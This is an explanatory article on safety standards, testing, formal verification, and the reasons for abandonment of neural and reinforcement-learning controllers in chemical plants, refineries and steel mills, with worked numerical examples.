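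A simple calculation shows the reason for the limit. Suppose several layers share only a processor, which fails with a probability of 0.001, and the rest of each layer fails with a probability of 0.1. Two layers fail together with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.1² = 0.011, which is close to the hundredfold reduction expected of independent layers. Three fail together with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.1³ = 0.002, twice the 0.001 expected. Marszal says that detailed analyses of real systems show the same pattern.

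A backup processor doesn't solve this. It takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed, and the two share parts and software. Under the standard, the two processors therefore aren't independent.

IEC 61511 separates control from safety less strictly than engineers sometimes suggest. It requires an ordinary control system to be separate "to the extent that" the safety system's integrity isn't compromised. The two systems may exchange information and even share a sensor or valve. But if a fault in the shared device would both upset the process and disable the protection, the company must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. A learned controller with dozens of inputs makes such sharing more tempting, because the safety system's sensors are often among the best in the plant.

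IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) is a new set of all parts of IEC 61511, dated June 2026. A new set can follow a change to just one part, so these rules may not have changed.

### May AI be part of the safety system?

So far the network has been outside the safety system, and putting it inside is a much bigger step. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI above level 1 and is neutral on it at level 1.

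A third edition is close. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, with the 2010 edition still the published one. IEC had registered the part on software for final approval in June. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, using three classes that come from TR 5469:

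- Class I is AI that developers can build and review fully under existing safety standards.
- Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist.
- Class III is AI for which nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods.

Deep-learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III. A 2025 draft under the same title from BSI, the British standards body, covers class I. It also covers class II when developers also follow a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The final wording may differ.

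That specification succeeds TR 5469, which sets no requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its first part as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against failures of an AI system, and for AI used to design safety functions. It was still in progress in 2026. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples, and the comment period on a draft ended in April.

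TR 5469 also classifies AI by how it is used, which matters more for most plants. The methanol controller isn't part of a safety function, but it can change how often the safety system has to act. TR 5469 gives this as its example of "usage level C", an indirect effect on safety. Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled. Level C fits the methanol controller better, because the shutdown's separate hardware doesn't stop the controller from raising the pressure too often. In TR 5469's example scheme, AI at level C may learn only before it goes into service. A network that adapts in service, as Siemens's did in steel mills, would have to qualify for level D.

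Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside process safety functions only in rare cases. They say it would need extra steps that existing standards don't cover, from data preparation to monitoring for drift. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how to verify machine learning in safety-critical uses. A pressure shutdown is also a poor candidate for AI, because simple logic already does a good job of comparing one reading with one limit.

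### What do governments advise?

CISA published the most detailed official advice in December 2025 with agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and because most of its sponsors are cybersecurity agencies, it carries less weight on process safety than a rule from a safety regulator would.

The guidance tells owners to first consider whether established technology would do the job. It also tells them to test AI away from the live plant, log its inputs and outputs, and work out in advance how to bypass or replace it. It says large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

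CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This is stricter than current practice at Yokkaichi or in refineries that use Imubit's controllers, where the controllers act every few minutes or faster and nobody approves each move. The guidance could accommodate such systems, because it proposes safety thresholds that trigger human intervention when the plant crosses them. Most of its examples involve detecting faults or advising operators, so it offers little detail on how a closed-loop controller should behave within those thresholds.

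Little regulation specifically addresses learned controllers. HSE's older guidance leaves the risk assessment to the operating company. The EU's AI Act, which Myklebust and colleagues quote, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other uses. That list doesn't include chemical plants, refineries or steel mills, and an ordinary controller isn't necessarily a safety component.

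### What gets past the barriers?

Most limits and alarms apply to each moment separately, but damage to equipment accumulates. Suppose a furnace tube lasts 100,000 hours at 600 °C and 30,000 hours at 620 °C, and the alarm is set at 640 °C. Engineers can estimate how much of its life the tube has used by dividing the hours at each temperature by the tube's life at that temperature and adding the results. A controller that keeps the tube at 600 °C uses about 9% of its life in a year. One that raises it to 620 °C for half the year uses 19% without setting off the alarm, and the tube lasts about five years instead of eleven.

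The safety system doesn't protect product quality either, because it measures pressure, and methanol with too much water in it can leave the column at a safe pressure.

The barriers can also act when nothing is wrong. A detector that checks the network's inputs every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If it gives a false warning once in 10,000 checks, the plant switches to conventional control needlessly about 53 times a year. If there are also two real faults a year, 96% of the warnings are false, and operators will soon stop taking them seriously. CISA advises owners to compare the number of false warnings with how often real faults occur. A false shutdown is worse than a needless switch to conventional control because the plant must then start up again, with the risks that Turner pointed out.

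A controller that does its job well can make a plant less safe. Qin and Badgwell note that the most profitable operating point often lies where several limits meet, so a successful controller keeps the plant as close to them as it can. Suppose a reactor shuts down at 200 °C. Under the old controls it ran at 180 °C with swings of 5 °C. A better controller halves the swings and runs it at 190 °C. The shutdown temperature is four swings away in both cases, so ordinary variation is no more likely to cause a shutdown. But if the cooling fails and the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, operators now have 10 minutes before the shutdown instead of 20, so the analysis should use a higher probability that they fail to act in time.

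Finally, a learned controller often brings a new computer, new data links and a vendor who wants access, all of which an attacker could use. The attacker might widen the limits, feed the network false readings or send harmful outputs that stay within the limits. Layer calculations treat failures as independent, but an attacker can cause several at once. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking over the controller, the alarms and the safety system together. That leaves only the relief valve, which has a 0.01 chance of failing, so the accident rate from attacks alone is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 years. This is ten times the rate from all the accidental failures in the first calculation. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 therefore requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, as Marszal explains on the Kenexis podcast.

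CISA recommends sending data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. This suits a system that advises operators. A closed-loop controller has to send commands to the valves, so it is safer to run it inside the plant network and send only copies of the data outside. Imubit says its remote monitoring works this way and never sends data into the control network. New versions of the model still have to be brought into the network, and each one gives an attacker a possible way in and changes a controller that the plant has already tested.

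## How much testing is enough before a learned controller acts alone?

At Yokkaichi, engineers tested the learned rule on a simulator, against past data and in advisory mode before it ran the two valves for 35 days. A thorough project tests the controller in six stages, each of which can expose errors that the others miss.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the historical data | Failed sensors, wrong times, periods of manual operation | Conditions that never occurred |
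| Tests on withheld data | A model that has only memorised its examples | Cause and effect the wrong way round |
| Inspection of the gains by engineers | Wrong signs and implausible sizes | Wrong timing, and combinations nobody looked at |
| Closed-loop simulation | Oscillation, slow recovery, bad reactions to equipment failures | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Advisory mode | Bad recommendations in real conditions | The results of moves that operators rejected |
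| Supervised closed loop | How the controller copes with the results of its own moves | Rare events |

The testing stages are less independent than they look, because withheld data come from the same plant records as the training data, and engineers often test a rule on the same simulator they used to train it.

### Why plant records can mislead

Cleaning the data can remove the most valuable examples. A filter that deletes every pressure reading more than three standard deviations from the average removes the false readings from broken transmitters, but also the real readings from the day the cooling water failed.

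A deeper problem is that the existing controls were reacting to the plant while the instruments recorded it. On the methanol column, let *y* be the tray's departure from its temperature setpoint, *u* the extra steam, *d* the effect of a disturbance, *g* the process gain and *K* the strength of a proportional controller. (The numbers in the worked examples are invented.)

$$y=gu+d,\qquad u=-Ky$$

In the earlier example of this loop, *g* is 8 °C per tonne per hour and *K* is 0.125. A colder feed leaves the tray 2 °C cold with 0.25 tonnes per hour of extra steam, and a warmer feed leaves it 2 °C warm with 0.25 tonnes per hour less. In every record the temperature departure is −8 times the extra steam, so a network that predicts temperature from steam learns a gain of −8 when the true gain is +8. The −8 is −1/*K*, which is determined by the controller, not the column.

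An integral term makes the records misleading in another way, because the controller then brings the tray back to 80 °C however much steam that takes. In the records, steam therefore appears to have no effect on temperature.

More records of the same kind don't help, and neither does a test on withheld data, because the withheld data contain the same false relationship. The network with a gain of −8 would score almost perfectly on such a test. An engineer who inspected the gain would reject it, because adding steam raises the temperature. For less familiar relationships, the plant needs deliberate experiments. If engineers add 0.1 tonnes per hour of steam at random times, the controller removes half of it, so on average the steam flow rises by 0.05 tonnes per hour and the tray warms by 0.4 °C. Dividing 0.4 by 0.05 gives the correct gain of 8.

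Experiments also fill gaps in the range of the data. *Static neural network process models* (1998) warns that production data may not include the best settings, which many projects hope to find, and recommends adding designed experiments.

A test on withheld data is too easy if engineers withhold minutes at random, because the network has usually been trained on the minutes just before and after. Withholding whole months makes the test harder and more realistic.

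Past data are even weaker evidence about a decision rule, because they rarely show what its moves would have done. Bloor and colleagues add that the statistical methods for estimating those effects assume the process hasn't changed since the data were recorded, but worn equipment is enough to make that assumption false.

### Testing on the simulator that trained the rule

In a simulator, engineers can cut off the cooling water or freeze a thermometer's reading and watch how the controller responds. The training reward is a poor way to score these tests because it depends on how the engineers defined it. Brandner and Lucia instead compared their trained networks by average batch time and by how often each one broke a limit, with the original recipe and a nonlinear model predictive controller (MPC) as benchmarks. They chose the network with the lowest percentage of violations.

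A rule can do well on a simulator because of the simulator's errors. Suppose training tries 100 rules, each of which would save 5% of the steam on the real column, and the simulator's estimate for each rule is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The rule that looks best will typically appear to save about 10%, and training picks it because of the error. Running that rule again on the same simulator won't reveal the error, because the simulator will give the same estimate.

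Physics missing from the simulator can do more damage than random error. If the simulator leaves out flooding, more steam and more reflux always make purer methanol in simulation, so the controller learns to raise both whenever purity drops. On the real column, this eventually causes flooding, which lowers purity, and the controller responds by adding more steam.

The best protection against a controller that exploits errors in its simulator is a second simulator, preferably one that other people built from other data. Engineers can also vary the gains, delays and fouling from run to run, so that the controller gains little by exploiting any single error. Bloor and colleagues describe a study that trained a controller-tuning network on many simulated processes with different dynamics. In another study, the software estimated the uncertainty of its model, penalised moves into regions where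 uncertainty was high, and kept a margin from the plant's limits that depended on the uncertainty.

### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

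| Time without a failure | Failure rates it rules out |
|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | Above one in 280 hours, or about 12 days |
| One year | Above one in 4 months |
| Four years | Above one in 16 months |
| 34 years | Above one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years |

The first and third rows match the two periods that ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have reported for the controller at Yokkaichi. The bound isn't an estimate of how often that controller fails, which may be very rarely. But a controller that failed every 50 days on average would have about an even chance of running for 35 days without a failure.

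The last row uses the lowest rate of dangerous failure that IEC 61511 lets analysts assume for an ordinary control system. Showing from operating experience alone that a learned controller meets that rate would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure, or about 54 years if one occurred.

A hundred identical controllers spread across several plants would accumulate 34 years of operation in about four months. Imubit says it has more than 100 controllers in closed loop, but they use models of different units, so a good record at one refinery is only indirect evidence about another.

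The calculation also rests on three assumptions that are doubtful for a learned controller.

The first assumption is that conditions stay constant. The 35 days at Yokkaichi fell in January and February, so they included no summer weather. Dangerous conditions may also be brief within a trial. If a sudden loss of waste heat affects a column 1% of the time, 840 hours include about eight hours of it. The record for those eight hours rules out only failure rates above about one in three hours.

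The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a network repeats its mistakes whenever the same conditions return. A year without failures may only mean that the conditions that cause them didn't occur.

Finally, the controller has to stay the same. Staff at Yokkaichi have replaced the model with another version, so the four years may not all come from a single controller.

Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. If operators take over whenever the controller performs badly, and the plant counts only off-specification product, a poor controller can have a perfect record. A better record also includes the takeovers and every time a fixed limit cut off the controller's output. These events are more common than accidents, so a few months of operation can provide useful evidence about them.

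### Evidence that takes less time

Limits on the output can replace some of the testing. If the DCS keeps a column's steam between 4 and 6 tonnes an hour, engineers can run the column at 4 and then at 6 under conventional control. If the column tolerates both, a network stuck at either value should do no great harm in similar conditions. This test doesn't show what would happen if the network swung back and forth between the limits.

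Simulator stress tests can cover many rare events. If a controller handles 3,000 random upsets without a failure, there is 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such upsets would cause one. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), a robotics paper, turns this kind of test into a design goal by looking for the largest range of scenarios in which a network breaks no limit over a set period. The result is useful for a plant only if the simulated upsets resemble the real ones.

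A controller needs less testing if independent barriers back it up. In the methanol column example, the alarm, safety system and relief valve all fail together once in 100,000 demands. Four years without a controller failure put an upper limit of about 0.75 a year on its failure rate, and multiplying the two gives at most one accident in about 130,000 years. Most of the protection in this estimate comes from the barriers, so the estimate holds only if they are independent.

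The amount of testing needed depends mainly on what a failure could do. A few months in closed loop may be enough for a controller whose worst permitted move wastes some steam. If a controller's failure alone could burst a vessel, no practical trial would be long enough.

### Proving properties of a network

Mathematical verification can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody tested. Take a small network that sets the steam *s* from the tray temperature *T*:

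$$s=5+0.2\max(0,\,80-T)-0.2\max(0,\,76-T)$$

The software has to prove that the steam never exceeds 6 tonnes an hour between 70 and 90 °C. Over the whole range, the second term is at most 2 and the third subtracts at least 0, so the upper bound is 7, which is too high to prove the limit. The software therefore splits the range at 76 °C. Above 76, the third term is zero and the second is at most 0.8, so the steam is at most 5.8. Below 76, the temperature cancels out and the steam is exactly 5.8, so the limit holds over the whole range.

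*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor.

The example closest to a process plant comes from the Large Hadron Collider's cooling towers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked a network that imitates an MPC. The network has four hidden layers of eight units each and uses three temperatures to choose a tower's operating mode and fan speed.

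In ventilation mode the fan should run at 60% to 100% of full speed, but the software found inputs for which the network broke this rule. It also found cases in which the tower did not stay in ventilation mode despite high temperatures. A specialised network verifier took less than a second to check the properties it could handle, while a general tool for checking industrial control programs took 41 minutes for the fan-speed rule alone.

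With the temperatures rounded to 0.1 °C, there were only 273,921 possible combinations, and the team could test them all in 288 seconds. This method doesn't scale, because each added input multiplies the number of combinations. At the same speed, a fourth input with 100 possible values would raise the testing time to eight hours, a fifth such input to a month and a sixth to nine years.

The network was a preliminary version, and CERN's slides *BE ICS activities* note that the laboratory had not deployed it. Verification therefore found the violations before deployment, which is an argument for using it.

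A proof is useful only if the property it covers states the requirement correctly. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe how a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it specific and a specialist turns it into a formula. They warn that misunderstandings are common along the way. A small example may be the printed code for the fan-speed rule in the cooling-tower paper, which appears to lack a "not" and, taken literally, would also flag correct behaviour. The team did replay a violation on a simulator of the control hardware and confirmed that it was real.

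### Proofs that include the plant

Proving that the steam stays below 6 tonnes doesn't prove that the column settles. For that, the proof needs a model of the plant, because each move changes the readings on which the network bases the next one. One method tracks the whole set of states the plant could reach, step by step. Another looks for a function *V* that works like a distance from the target and gets smaller at every step:

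$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)$$

Here *x* is the state of the plant, π is the network and *f* is the plant model that gives the next state. If the condition holds everywhere except at the target in a region that the process can't leave, the process approaches the target and stays near it. Unlike the guarantee from the step-by-step method, this one has no time limit.

Verification tools can handle only much smaller networks when the plant is included. According to Fink and colleagues, the best tools have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of units when the networks are checked without the plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 closed-loop problems, including aircraft, pendulums and a spacecraft but no chemical process. The networks had at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Eleven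 of the problems covered no more than 50 consecutive decisions, which is less than an hour on a column with one decision a minute.

Some results show how fragile these proofs are. Simulations of the spacecraft looked safe, but no tool could prove that it was safe for the full range of starting conditions. For one pendulum, three tools proved that the controller met its requirement when it acted every 0.05 seconds, but a fourth, which modelled the controller as acting continuously, found a violation. Changing how often a plant's controller runs could likewise invalidate a proof.

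The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. In a robot-navigation problem, one network was trained on whole sets of possible states and another was trained in the usual way, on single points. One tool verified the first in about 2 seconds but needed almost 7 minutes for the second.

Work on chemical processes is at an earlier stage. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) calculates exactly how far an MPC's plan can fall short of the best one, for every starting point in a region around the target. Its chemical example is a stirred tank with two state variables, one input and a planning horizon of one to five steps. The method is relevant because a neural network that imitates MPC also produces imperfect plans, but the example checks an MPC rather than a network.

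Other researchers start from a controller they already trust. Khodaverdian, Gohil and Christofides (2025), in *Neural network implementation of model predictive control with stability guarantees*, train a network on an MPC's decisions so that it can replace the MPC with less computing while keeping the guarantees. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2023), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, check such a copy by calculating the largest possible difference between the network and a controller known to be stable. If the difference is small enough, they can prove that the network is stable too. Braniff and Tian copy linear MPC exactly, so there is no difference to check, but their guarantee covers only the linear model. They have copied controllers with more than 2,000 operating regions, which is large enough for real use.

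At these sizes, verification works better for a small network that sets a few valves than for one that sets targets for a whole refinery unit with dozens of inputs. A proof about single decisions is the easiest to obtain, and it doesn't depend on a plant model.

### What has to be tested again after a change?

A change to the network or the plant invalidates some of the earlier evidence.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
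|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Tests of the output limits and interlocks | Gains, proofs, simulations and operating record |
| New catalyst | Proofs about the network's single decisions | Everything that depended on how the plant responds |
| New feed | Tests that already covered similar feeds | Tests and proofs for readings outside the old range |
| Wider output limits | Proofs about the network before its output is limited | Plant tests at the limits, and the analysis of the barriers |

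A new catalyst can make a controller unstable even if the network is unchanged, as in the earlier example where a higher process gain caused a growing oscillation. A proof that the network's output stays within its limits would still be correct but wouldn't prevent the instability.

A new feed can take the plant outside the range that a proof covers. The cooling-tower checks limited one of the temperatures to between 20 and 25 °C, so none of the results apply at 26 °C, even if the network behaves well there.

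Each time a plant retrains its controller, the operating record starts again from zero. If it retrains every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours, and even 730 hours without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 243 hours. The controller for the algae tanks retrained every day, so a failure-free run by one version could rule out only rates above one failure in eight hours. When a controller changes this often, it makes more sense to test the whole retraining procedure, including the checks that decide whether a new version may go into service. The same applies to Siemens's steel-mill networks, which changed after every strip.

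Engineers don't have to redo all of the work from scratch for each new version. They can keep a library of past upsets and test each version against it. They can also let the new version calculate its moves alongside the old one, without sending them to the plant, and investigate where the two disagree. For a network as small as CERN's, repeating all the single-decision tests takes minutes. Engineers should keep the old version available, although it may no longer be safe either after a catalyst change.

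The tests restart only if somebody recognises that the process or the controller has changed. Marszal remarks that changes to basic control loops generally bypass a plant's formal change procedure, which is worrying because a retrained network can look like a routine software update. The procedure should cover model versions, training data and output limits, as well as changes to the catalyst and feed that process engineers might not think to report to the control team. Fouling and wear are harder to manage this way because they develop gradually, with no single date on which to restart the tests.

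## Why were learned systems switched off or replaced?

Companies announce new control systems far more often than they announce dropping them. The published cases fall into four groups: networks that never did better than something simpler, models that became inaccurate as the plant changed, controllers that operators distrusted and stopped using, and products that lost their supplier's support. The last three problems also lead plants to abandon ordinary MPC, which is much more common and therefore better documented.

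### Networks that did no better than something simpler

Gepford, Spangler and colleagues (2000), in *Neural Network Limitations and Database Requirements*, tried a network on a laboratory flotation system, which uses bubbles to separate minerals, and on a gold plant's autoclave, a pressure vessel that oxidises stubborn ore so that the plant can extract the gold. The network learned the laboratory data easily but had much more trouble with the autoclave's data, which contained noise, time delays and unmeasured disturbances. Adaptive linear models, which keep updating a weighted sum of the readings, did as well as the network.

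Noise alone can produce this result. Suppose engineers fit a model with *p* adjustable numbers to *n* measurements whose random noise has variance σ². As a rough rule, the model's average squared error on new data, beyond the noise itself, is

$$b^2+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *b* is the error that remains because the model has the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The second term is the error from fitting the noise. For example, suppose a linear model with 5 coefficients and a *b*² of 0.25 and a network with 50 weights and a *b*² of zero are each fitted to 500 measurements. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) In a laboratory with little noise, where σ² is 0.25, the linear model's error is about 0.25 and the network's is 0.025. In a noisy plant where σ² is 4, the errors are 0.29 and 0.40, so the linear model is more accurate even though it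 still misses the curve.

*Optimizing, Adaptive Process Control for Phosphate Flotation* (Karr and Scheiner, 2000) describes an extreme version of this problem at the Swift Creek phosphate mine. The controller was meant to set the flow of fatty acid, which helps the bubbles pick up phosphate. One analyser served four process lines in turn, so each line got only three readings an hour. A useful model had at least 18 adjustable numbers, and collecting 18 readings took six hours. A model with as many adjustable numbers as readings can match its data almost perfectly, including the noise. Karr and Scheiner found that a model usually stayed useful for less than six hours, so their software had to retrain continuously.

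The controller never ran the plant, partly because of safety, data problems and confidentiality agreements. In a simulation of one 24-hour period, it recovered 94.6% of the phosphate, while the operators had recovered 95.8% with the same average flow of fatty acid. The simulator was the same kind of neural network that the controller relied on, so the test, if anything, favored the controller. The operators had years of experience and could examine a handful of the waste or listen to the machinery. They were already running the plant close to its best, which left little to gain.

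Karr and Scheiner suggested a much simpler alternative, a curve drawn from the operators' own records that gives the amount of fatty acid for each grade of feed. They hadn't tried the curve in control either, but it would hardly need the full-time computer engineer they expected the adaptive system to require.

Modelling a process for a neural-network controller can save money even if the controller never works. *Installation Of A Supervisory Control System At A Gold Pressure-Oxidation Plant* (Spangler, 1997) describes a system at FirstMiss Gold that used Pavilion's neural-network software. Its main purpose was to control the preconditioning circuit, but it never did. It did control the limestone feed to another circuit, which saved $31,000 a month. The engineers saved more, $54,000 a month, from process changes suggested by what they learned while modelling the preconditioning circuit.

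Other results from the same industry favour networks. Cho, Vance and colleagues (1997), in *Neural network-based nonlinear model predictive control vs. linear quadratic gaussian control*, found neural MPC superior to a linear controller for grinding and leaching ore, though they worked with historical data and simulation models. One of them, Prisbrey, later co-wrote the autoclave study, so its less favourable result didn't come from a sceptic. Burdett, McKay and colleagues (1999) report in *Adaptive Control In Processing Gold Ore* that a system at Cortez Gold Mines in Nevada took about 80 person-weeks to install and test, then paid for itself within two weeks through higher throughput. The system combined continually adapting networks with expert rules, so the networks' contribution can't be isolated. This combination fits Gepford and colleagues' conclusion from the autoclave that a network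 needs support from other control tools.

### A network that lasted twenty years

The steelmaker Salzgitter replaced a neural system that had been in service for more than 20 years. Salzgitter Flachstahl's *Automatic Temperature Control (ATC) for hot strip mill* (2025) explains that the network graded each finished strip by how well its final rolling temperature had met the target, taking many other measurements into account. Despite the system's name, it did not control the mill, but a wrong output could pass poor steel or hold back good steel.

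Over those two decades the steel grades and the rolling process changed, and the system needed to be modified. A bachelor's thesis compared several machine-learning methods with a set of rules. The available data was insufficient for machine learning, so the company chose the rules. The new system divides each strip into segments and checks the temperatures before and after cooling against limits for that grade and thickness. If every point is within its limits, the strip passes automatically. Otherwise an expert decides, using notes that the software generates.

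Salzgitter Flachstahl doesn't explain what the data lacked. A mill records plenty of temperatures, so perhaps there were too few strips that people had judged good or bad under the new conditions. Rules avoid that problem because staff can edit a table when a tolerance changes instead of collecting examples.

This is weak evidence against neural networks themselves. The old network lasted a long time for plant software, and the company's difficulty was in training its replacement.

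### Every fitted model goes stale

Siemens partly blamed drift for the failure of its first networks in steel plants, but drift affects models of every kind. In the 2009 Japanese survey, respondents named loss of accuracy as the process changed in 29% of their answers about soft-sensor problems, and almost none of those soft sensors used neural networks. Kaneko and Funatsu, in *Adaptive Soft Sensor Model Using Online Support Vector Regression*, add that when a soft sensor has degraded, it becomes hard to identify the cause of an abnormal situation in the plant. As of 2013, Kano and Fujiwara still regarded a maintenance-free soft sensor as a goal for research.

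MPC performance can also decline over time. Something as simple as a fouled heat exchanger can degrade the model, writes David Shook of the software company Matrikon in *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, October 2006). Engineers may even have to redesign the controller if the time material takes to travel through the process changes, according to *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023).

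The decay is easy to miss because MPC is robust. Kano and Ogawa say it can keep a plant stable with errors of about 50% in its model. The simple controller described earlier, for example, still reaches its target if the true gain is half or one and a half times the model's value, and no alarm sounds. But the swings last longer, so the plant needs a wider safety margin, and the controller no longer saves much of the money it used to, even though it is still switched on.

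Honeywell's white paper *Sustaining Advanced Process Control Benefits with Digital Twin Enabled Platforms* and the university thesis *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement* are among the sources that quantify this.

| Measure for APC, mostly MPC | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time switched on, Shell survey | 86% | Oil & Gas Journal |
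| Share of time switched on, ethylene plants | 77% | Oil & Gas Journal |
| Value remaining within three years | Commonly only 50% | Oil & Gas Journal |
| Loss of benefit within three years, user survey | 30% to 50% on average | Honeywell |
| Typical life of a project | 18 to 48 months | *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement* |
| Answers naming the response to deterioration as an MPC maintenance problem | 33% | Kano and Ogawa |

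Matrikon and Honeywell sell software that monitors controllers, so they profit from the belief that controllers decay. But plant owners describe the same pattern. Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira report in *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time* that APC gradually stops delivering its benefits without proper maintenance. They draw on experience at Braskem with 11 polymer lines at seven sites.

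The time a controller spends switched on is also a poor measure of its value. If an operator narrows the permitted steam flow from between 4 and 6 tonnes an hour to between 4.95 and 5.05, the controller can be on all year and achieve almost nothing. A controller that lasts only 18 months can still make money, since the thesis gives a payback time of two months to a year.

A neural network is harder to repair than a simpler model. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues explain in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that engineers often choose a simple model with a gain, a delay and a time constant, even when a more complicated one would fit better. A non-specialist can see whether each of those numbers is plausible and correct it by hand. Nobody can do that with a network's weights, though engineers can inspect and limit its gains. A network is also more prone to gain inversion when the plant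 drifts into new operating conditions.

The plant tests needed to fit linear models have meanwhile become easier. Forbes and colleagues describe a test at a Saudi Aramco refinery in which software moved seven inputs at once while the controller kept running. The test took about four days, and an engineer still had to check the new models before they went into service.

Automatic adaptation only partly solves the problem. Kano and Ogawa warn that if a plant stays in a narrow range for a while, a model that keeps updating adapts too closely to that range and works badly outside it. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) criticises a family of newer methods for adapting constantly without testing whether performance has become unacceptable or has recovered.

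### When support disappears

Microsoft's Project Bonsai was a service for training industrial controllers by reinforcement learning. Microsoft promoted it as a way for engineers without an AI background to build such systems, and its customers included the chemicals business of the Thai company SCG. In February 2023, *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) relayed reports that Microsoft had laid off about 100 people in a team known internally as Project Bonsai. An unnamed source said the company wanted to prioritise projects that would bring in revenue sooner.

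Microsoft shut Bonsai down later that year, according to *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023). Greener suggests that the company's partnership with OpenAI had drawn attention away from Bonsai, but this is an inference. Neither article mentions a technical failure, so the shutdown is poor evidence about whether reinforcement learning works in plants.

A trained controller may keep running after its supplier leaves, but the plant then needs another way to retrain it at the next catalyst change. SCG was probably better prepared for this than most customers, because its own staff had done the coding.

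Support can also disappear inside a company. Shook describes engineers who commission a controller and then move to another project, often with little handover and inadequate documentation. In the Japanese survey, the transfer of engineering skills accounted for 44% of the answers about problems with MPC maintenance, a larger share than deteriorating performance. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, finds that the engineers responsible for APC often spend only 15% to 20% of their time on it, partly because managers believe it runs itself. A neural network needs the same attention, and also someone who knows how to retrain it.

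### Operators and the off switch

Operators can take a controller out of service without a decision by management. Shook says operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes the plant towards limits they don't understand. According to Forbes and colleagues, operators may then leave it off for the rest of the shift. Moreira and colleagues say an operator may hesitate to turn a controller back on without knowing why somebody turned it off.

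That hesitation matters a good deal. If a running controller has a probability *s* of being off by the next shift, and a stopped one has a probability *r* of being on again, then in the long run it is on for this share of the time:

$$\frac{r}{r+s}$$

If *s* is 1 in 20 and *r* is 1 in 5, the controller is on 80% of the time, close to the surveyed figures. If uncertainty about the reason for the last stop halves *r*, the controller is on only 67% of the time, even though it is no worse.

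Operators sometimes switch off a controller that is right. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate loops would bring the first moisture back to its target and leave the second one wrong. MPC instead lets the first moisture go below its target to bring the second one closer. This looks like an overreaction to someone used to single loops. Some operators make the opposite mistake and hand over all responsibility to the controller, then blame it for every problem.

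Besides the problem of trust, manual control skills fade without practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it oscillate. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore take over like a beginner. Inner Airmanship (2018) also quotes her points that designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and that people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

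The butadiene column at Yokkaichi shows how much practice operators can lose. They used to adjust its two valves every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year between them. The learned rule now makes those adjustments. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift, but would presumably have to if the rule failed during a snowstorm.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, replies that poor design is at fault, not automation itself. Automatic equipment often gives people too little feedback while things are going well, so they are unprepared when it reaches its limits. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the controller expects to take the process and which constraints are restricting it. This information would have explained the paper machine's behaviour, but it is harder to provide for a network that outputs a valve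 position without predicting anything.

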